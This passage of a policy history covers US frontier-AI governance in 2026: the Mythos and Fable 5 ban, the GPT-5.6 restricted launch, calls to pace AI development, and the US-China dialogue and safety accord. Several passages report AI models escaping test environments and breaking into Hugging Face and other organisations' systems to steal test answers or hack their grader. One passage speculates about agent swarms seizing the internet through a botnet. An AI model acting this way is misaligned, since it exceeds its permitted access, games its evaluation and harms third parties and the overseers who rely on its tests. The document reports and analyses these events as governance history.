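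If weaker models could do the same things, removing Fable 5 protected very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders could not easily judge the claim because the government did not publish its evidence. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, called the directive "baffling", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The administration had been willing to loosen controls on chip sales to China, yet it was cutting off close allies who used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems.

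The government eased the controls in stages. *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that on 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and institutions, without publicly explaining how it selected them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

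According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which 9to5Mac quotes, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. Anthropic had also trained a new filter to block the reported technique, though this meant refusing more harmless requests. By Anthropic's account, government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the ban began, and found them "extraordinarily strong".

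Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the episode a major change in how the United States controls frontier AI, after "recurring flip-flopping".

### OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

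OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. It had thought it might need to stagger the release, but hadn't expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June it launched the model to around 20 companies. OpenAI's announcement said more mildly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said the government had to clear customers first.

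Axios (2026) reports that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and that the administration had lifted the restrictions by 8 July. OpenAI said this was not how it preferred to release models. It was legally free to refuse, but it agreed while its closest competitor's best public model was offline by government order.

### The unpublished framework

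The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not publish the text or say who had seen it, although Trump's order classified only the benchmarks and the threshold. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it.

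Outsiders know the terms only through people who attended or heard about these meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model is closed-source, state of the art and a national security risk, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. A group of officials from different agencies reviews the model for up to 30 days. They had asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

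The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan notes that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American framework could hardly have bound Alibaba or DeepSeek. American developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models because the government appears to have approved them.

Under one reported term, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the review, and the developer's own employees have only limited access to it. Companies use unreleased models in their own work, so a month of limited access could slow them down a little. But a company that submits a nearly finished model may already have been using it for some time, and the reported terms do not prevent the company from training its next model.

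### Objections from senators and advocacy groups

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August. In the letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they accepted that officials might have been responding to real dangers but called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked nine questions, including which laws allowed the government to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States and how an affected company could appeal. They also asked what the legal basis was for any model changes that officials had demanded while raising the possibility of export controls.

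The senators turned the race argument against the administration, writing that some customers will choose Chinese models if they cannot tell when Washington might switch off an American one. Their most striking evidence was that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June ban, though this is suggestive at best because share prices move for many reasons. They wanted Congress to write the rules for reviewing frontier models into law.

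Representative Lori Trahan objected that oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

In a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to keep some parts secret, but feared that rules known only to the largest companies would entrench those companies and let them shape the regulation. It is reasonable to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass. The case for withholding what the groups most wanted disclosed, such as the framework's standards and structure, is much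 weaker. The White House had not released the framework by the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### How voluntary the review was

Between mid-June and early July 2026, two leading companies in effect needed government approval to offer their best models. Anthropic could not legally restore access without the Commerce Department's consent, and OpenAI chose not to release GPT-5.6 widely until officials were satisfied. At the end of July, it was still unclear whether the coming framework would be truly voluntary, as Hess (2026) observed in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

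A company may decline a review under the agreement of 4 August, but it now knows that the Commerce Department can demand an export licence for a model already on sale. When Lutnick dropped such a demand, one reason he gave was Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future releases. The companies therefore negotiated under some pressure, even if they also wanted the government's help in getting their tools to cyber defenders.

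The government was still far from running a licensing system. It held back only a few models, each for weeks, and then allowed their general release or, for Mythos 5, wider access. It published no standard for models to meet, so a company could not be sure of passing or show that officials had been wrong to refuse.

### Blocking a release and halting development

These were release blocks, or requests with much the same effect, and Anthropic and OpenAI remained free to train other models.

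Garekar concludes that the White House has proved it has a "kill switch" on matters of national security and cybersecurity. That claim has some support, since the Commerce Department got a leading company to withdraw its best models within hours by sending one letter, without a court order or new law. A release block can also slow development indirectly by cutting off revenue that would pay for the next model.

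But halting development would be harder. Fable 5 was a public product on servers that Anthropic controlled, and anyone could try to use it to check whether the company had obeyed. Training runs happen out of sight, and officials might not know that one was under way, since Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement. They would also have to decide which kinds of work to forbid and watch every capable developer at once, perhaps for years. It is also doubtful that export-control law, which the government used in June because there was no law on AI safety, could support a wider halt.

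Blocking a model's release also does not prevent harm it does while still in the laboratory. The five senators cited a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network.

The June ban is better evidence that the administration was willing to hold back a leading American model it thought dangerous. One analyst told GZERO Media that this willingness depends on China being several months away from releasing a comparable model. A lead that long would easily outlast an 18-day ban but might not outlast a six-month pause.

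## AI companies ask for a slowdown and the president refuses, July to September 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market over the company's objections. Three months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked governments to help slow frontier AI development across the industry. The heads of Anthropic's main rivals agreed, but President Trump refused.

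### The statement of 28 July

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. A week later more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

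In a single sentence, they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had called the June directive baffling, signed as an OpenAI employee. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

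In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training their largest models immediately. The 2026 request was much easier to sign, because people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was needed could still support it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatories a day after publication, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early tally that thezvi reproduces shows 546 signatories from Anthropic (roughly 10% of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google (2%). Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

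OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI believed that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.

Nate Soares of MIRI, the nonprofit that had pressed senators in 2024 to consider risks beyond misuse, thought the signatories were still playing down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it at once. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and was necessary to get so many people to sign.

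Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on Capitol Hill on 29 July that he had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" with White House officials. He also said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In 2023 he had told the Senate that developers might find something they did not understand and have to pause. By his account, this had now happened, because the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

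Altman's reported remarks do not include the officials' response. The White House does not appear to have answered the signatories publicly that summer. The voluntary framework it finished in early August covers releases but not the speed of development.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In early September, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Pachocki hoped for voluntary slowdowns and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, then resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

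In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

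He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He said current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers could now make good use of extra time.

Amodei proposed three steps:

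1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
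3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The second step comes closest to a cap because it would limit how fast capability may grow, though he set no figure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and described the third step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

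Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he also argued democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead was only several months, as one analyst had suggested after the June ban, democracies could not safely delay by a year or two on their own unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less American work to copy. Most of the extra time would then have to come from an agreement with China, and Amodei was cautious about whether that was possible.

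By that Saturday night, his rivals Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had nevertheless all agreed in public, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. The next day he welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but said companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. None of the executives appears to have promised to slow down by a specific amount.

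### Trump's refusals

Trump dismissed fears of human extinction when he left Dallas on Thursday 10 September, two days before the essay. He gave his first reported answer to the chief executives on Sunday 13 September, at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he told reporters, but complained that negative forces were "bringing up things that won't happen", as Stanciuc reports. He wanted to keep the American lead over China. On the flight home that day, he told them that the country was "leading by a lot" and that AI would bring "more good than bad".

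He was harsher on 14 September, when he wrote on Truth Social, his social media site, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and claimed that only China was happy about it.

That day Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. In the roughly five-minute call, Trump said of the warnings, "It's a hoax," and promised that robots would not take over the world, according to Garekar. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that Trump attributed the efforts to slow AI to political motives or a Chinese scheme. Huang agreed with him about the hoax but also praised an Anthropic whistleblower's courage, according to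 Stanciuc's *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that frontier developers train on, so Huang had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown.

Vice President Vance left room for regulation when he spoke to reporters the same Monday, although Trump had just ruled out any guardrail except himself. Vance said the administration was "concerned" about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly". But he found it odd that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and thought it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

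Trump did not soften his position over the next ten days. On 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that he had called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". He was rejecting a pause, although the phrase could be read as calling for one. Gold presents the remark as part of the White House's insistence that development must accelerate without governments setting ground rules.

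### Sacks and the antitrust waiver

David Sacks took a different position from Trump. He had left his White House post in March, so he was not stating administration policy, though he still chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. On 13 September he wrote that he supported the companies' decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

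Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit production, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Sacks accused the companies of wanting the law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also rejected any government approval process that would replace product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. He thought the companies already faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that this gave them a selfish reason to be careful.

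Liability has one clear advantage over a waiver because it gives every company a reason to be cautious without letting them negotiate with each other. But courts usually award damages after the harm, and a botnet of the kind Amodei described could cost more than a company can pay. Liability also does little about foreign rivals that American courts cannot easily reach.

Sacks's advice about slowing down also has a gap. He told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". If he meant an agreement between them, they might need the waiver he wanted to deny them. If he meant that each should decide separately, he had not dealt with their main complaint, that a company which slows down alone loses ground to the others. Constantin reports that Sacks answered this complaint by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier. That is a fair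 point, since both were ahead of most rivals, but each still had to worry about the other and about Google.

Some people who wanted more regulation shared his suspicion of the waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Altman's willingness to begin without an exemption also suggests that the companies could do part of the work lawfully. Each company can admit evaluators or adopt better safeguards on its own. A joint limit on how fast each company advances would slow the frontier most, but it also raises the greatest legal difficulty.

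### How strong the objections were

Trump's argument about China did not apply well to Amodei's proposal. Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", so he wanted to limit any slowdown by democracies. The companies asking for a slowdown were also the ones Trump was counting on to beat China. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, but the plan would be a gift only if the United States slowed by more than its lead.

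A better version of the objection is that nobody can measure the lead precisely, so a government that uses up most of it on a slowdown has little left if its estimate was wrong or China makes an unexpected advance. Trump did not make this argument, perhaps because he was claiming that the United States led "by a lot", which would leave more room to slow down.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he questions what leading in AI means. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other runs AI in more factories and vehicles. He also cites a warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. If that is right, racing ahead carries security risks that Trump's slogan leaves out.

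Sacks and Trump both questioned the companies' motives, but their arguments are hard to reconcile. Sacks repeated his 2025 charge of "regulatory capture", this time through rules that would protect the leading companies by hobbling newer rivals. Trump suggested the rules would ruin those leaders, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

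Sacks's version deserves more attention than the other. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If all the leaders slow equally, whoever is ahead tends to stay ahead. Karpf wanted regulation but didn't want the industry to design it.

Anthropic answered that it tries to propose rules that burden the leaders and spare smaller competitors, and cited its support for California's SB 53, which spares small developers. The newsletter The Code archived a reply to the charge of regulatory capture in which the company wrote that its preferred form of pacing would restrain the best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". The company conceded that this would hurt the frontier laboratories' business interests. Yet Amodei had written in his essay that coordinated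 pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both claims can be true only if the leaders lose ground to smaller challengers but not to one another. Without specific rules, nobody could tell how much Anthropic stood to gain or lose.

A company can profit from a true warning. The strongest evidence that these warnings were more than a business strategy is that they also came from people with no obvious stake in Anthropic's success, including Coxon, who had just resigned, and hundreds of employees of its competitors.

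Trump's most important objection was that he did not believe in the risk, because someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to give up anything to avoid it. He was partly answering a claim that Amodei had not made. Amodei's most immediate fear was a swarm of software agents spreading through the internet, which requires no robots, and a smaller attack had already happened in July. The government had also imposed the June ban because it feared cyberattacks, which weakened Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax.

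A sceptic could reasonably question Amodei's timetable. The July agents did little economic damage, and his worry that agents could take over the whole internet within a year rests largely on his judgement about how fast capabilities would grow and how slowly alignment would improve. He did not give a probability. Those doubts were a good reason to ask for his evidence, but Trump does not appear to have done so in public.

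### The possibility of a joint slowdown

In his reported remarks that September, Trump spoke as though only the United States would slow down and China would benefit. None of those remarks addressed a reciprocal pause, or even a milder slowdown that China would share. Sacks discussed what American companies should do, and Vance discussed domestic regulation. So the administration had refused to slow down alone and had shown no interest in the risks that might justify slowing down together, but it had not publicly considered an offer in which China would also slow down.

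The companies had not asked for a reciprocal pause either. The July signatories wanted international tools that could support one. Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on pacing but opposed a halt. China might also be reluctant to accept his proposal, since he wanted to preserve the American lead and keep the chip controls that Beijing had objected to for years. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington would have to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

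Trump had an opportunity to find out what China would accept, because he hosted President Xi Jinping on a state visit that same month.

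## The White House accord and the talks with China, September to December 2026

Within about two weeks of President Trump calling the warnings about AI a hoax, his administration made two agreements about AI risks. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six American companies. Neither agreement slows frontier development, but either could in principle lead to a measure that does.

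### From Beijing to Washington

The contact began during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said this. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* adds that little cooperation had followed the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

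Opinions differed on how much the Beijing meeting had achieved. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's official account explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. Junmin Wang, a sociologist who contributed to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the leaders with moving AI into a more pragmatic kind of strategic dialogue.

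In July, Reuters reported that the US and Chinese governments planned to discuss the risks of frontier models in September, before Xi's visit. These would be their first talks on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). US officials had their own reason to want the talks, because they had been worried about AI-driven cyberattacks since April.

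Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Intellectual property protection, an American complaint about China, was also expected to be near the top of the agenda. If Chinese officials shared these suspicions, they would probably have seen an American offer of a reciprocal pause as a trick to protect a shrinking lead. Trump similarly attributed calls for a slowdown at home partly to a Chinese scheme.

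Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit and focused on setting up the incident channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amounted to national security threats. Bessent had been pressing for faster work on AI risks since at least May. His role helps explain how the administration could negotiate about the danger in the same month that the president dismissed it.

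### What the two governments announced

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments then published lists of results, which were nearly identical on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits", and a bilateral channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two measures as the seventh of its eight items. Both lists said that another exchange would take place by the end of November.

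The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Xinhua used "AI" throughout its account and called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the claim that China accepted the new term rests on the American account alone. On 29 September, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its own usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

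The new dialogue is about AI in general, and its title doesn't mean that Trump and Xi were negotiating over the kind of superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wanted to prohibit. The renaming could also make later limits harder to draft, because a ban on "super intelligence" would, in the administration's vocabulary, cover all AI, including chatbots and spam filters.

The incident channel is the more concrete of the two measures, but neither government explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel's obvious use is to prevent misunderstandings. For example, if an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an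 attack. Such a case is plausible because American models had already broken into other companies' systems that summer.

The channel would be more relevant to a pause if governments also used it to report dangerous behaviour that developers had caught inside their laboratories. Such reports could persuade both sides that they face the same problem. But they would also reveal how capable each country's unreleased models are, so neither government would probably volunteer them. The alert system the United States proposed before the summit would have covered only threats to national security.

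CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because these might keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Neither government's list mentions pausing, capping or pacing. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough to allow discussion of a limit on development, but Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that while the United States was committed to dialogue, the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". His position, like his speech to the Security Council a year earlier, would rule out an international agency with power over American laboratories, but not necessarily an agreement that each government enforced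 at home.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

The two governments met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent described an understanding there that humans would stay involved in major military decisions.

Taken at face value, this covers more than the 2024 agreement, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Major military decisions" could include a conventional missile strike or a large cyberattack. But Bessent spoke of humans being involved, which is weaker than the human control Biden and Xi affirmed. A person can be involved in a decision by approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds. Much would depend on which decisions count as major, and on how either country could find out what happens inside the other's command posts.

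The understanding is at most a political commitment. It concerns how armed forces use AI, so a country could honour it completely while training ever larger models. The American military had less to lose from it than from a limit on development, because commanders generally want to keep authority over important decisions anyway.

It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was also the exchange that both governments had promised for November. In September they referred to the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted Bessent's talks before the summit as the first. A second session would be one more than the Biden administration held. There is no public sign that a pause or a cap was on the agenda in Shenzhen, although officials could have discussed one in private.

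### The text of the accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence four days after Xi's visit ended. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and has one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company; Sam Altman gave a keynote at its developer conference that day. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

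The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes much of it. The companies then commit to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
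2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the language about hacking to several disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also reported incidents. The first layer therefore addresses a problem that three of the six companies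 had recently reported.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by also covering training, when a model may already be able to do harm inside the laboratory. The earlier commitments were mostly about testing models before release. The accord also treats a model's own unintended behaviour as a danger, alongside misuse by people. In signing it, the president asked companies to monitor alignment, a year after Kratsios dismissed existential risk at the United Nations.

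The accord has no means of enforcement and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Auditors' reports go to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers requires the company to give the findings to the government or the public. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but it sets no date or condition for doing so.

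### The task force and its deadlines

An administration task force is responsible for carrying out the accord. It formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). His appointment kept AI oversight in the national security agencies, an arrangement Representative Lori Trahan had objected to in August.

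The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and agreed on deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls "four central goals". These goals correspond to the accord's four layers.

| Layer | What is due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Minimum standards | 31 January 2027 |
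| Internal team | Each company forms one | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Each company hires one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Board reviews | January 2027 |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the January dates for standards and board reviews. Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty for missing any of the dates.

Each company must choose its auditor a month before anyone has to settle the minimum standards for the controls being audited, which is an odd order. It may have a practical purpose, since auditors can start learning how a company works and help write sensible standards. But a company choosing an auditor in December can also ask each candidate how strict it intends to be and pick a lenient one. Bullock saw the same weakness in the Illinois law, and the accord has no equivalent of the auditor licensing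 in the draft Great American AI Act to correct it.

The content of the standards will matter more than the dates. A standard might only require a company to have a monitoring system and record what it detects. A stricter one could require the company to stop a training run when the monitoring system fails or when a model tries to escape from its test environment. The companies have promised to write standards together, which suggests that they will have a large say in how strict the standards are.

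### What either agreement restrains

The accord imposes neither a pause nor a cap. A company may begin a training run of any size on the day it signs, and none of the four layers identifies a finding that would require it to stop. The accord also sets no limit on developers' training compute, capability or rate of progress.

The accord's audit provision comes a little closer to a release block. If an auditor finds that a company's controls are failing, the board committee is responsible for making sure the company repairs them. The committee could hold a model back until then, but the accord requires only the repair, so it could also let the company release the model before fixing the controls. The government gained no new power over releases by signing, and it kept the export controls it had used in June.

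The accord does not call for anyone to slow down, but pacing is the restraint it is most likely to produce, as a side effect. Monitoring takes staff and computing power that a company could otherwise use for its next model, and repairs take time. Nobody has published an estimate of the delay, which may well be trivial for companies of this size.

The agreements with China restrain frontier AI development even less. The dialogue requires the two governments to talk, and the channel lets them contact each other after something has gone wrong. The Shenzhen understanding restricts only military conduct.

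The administration accepted the three steps in Amodei's September essay only in part. The accord includes outside evaluators but makes their use voluntary and doesn't specify what access they get. It omits the common limit on the rate of progress. The dialogue with China could provide a place for the international coordination he wanted, though the two sides had not announced any intention to use it that way. Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to outside evaluators before the accord, so its third layer probably changed more at the other four companies.

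### First steps, or a substitute for limits

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The talks with China could reasonably be seen the same way. Two governments cannot negotiate a reciprocal limit if their officials have never discussed the subject, and the Trump administration had held no formal talks on AI with China before September. The two governments would also need a way to raise suspicions of cheating, and an incident channel could develop into one. In the United States, a cap would be easier to enforce on a developer with working monitoring and an outside auditor than on one with neither.

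The Cold War offers some support. Berkowitz notes that people have compared the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, and reached their first agreement limiting strategic missiles in 1972. But they had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, so the hotline can hardly have caused the treaty, and both kept building missiles for years after it was set up. A hotline makes an arms race less likely to end in an accidental war, but it doesn't make either side want to stop racing.

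The less favourable view is that the administration chose talk and self-policing because it did not want limits, and its officials more or less said so. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump compared the document to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Kratsios, when describing the dialogue, mainly said what it must never become, and none of these officials presented the accord as preparation for a limit.

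Self-policing has defenders who do not see it as an evasion. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard the industry sets for itself, but grants that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Companies know their own models best. Six companies agreed to the four layers within weeks of the chief executives' appeal, while Congress had failed to pass a frontier AI law in more than three years of trying. A voluntary accord can also change quickly as the models do.

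But self-policing works only if a company acts on bad news that costs it money. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, OpenAI already had people doing something like the work of the second layer, but nobody who could make the executives listen. The fourth layer is a sensible response, because the auditors and safety staff would report to directors who do not run the company. Those directors still have a duty to shareholders, however, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at the time.

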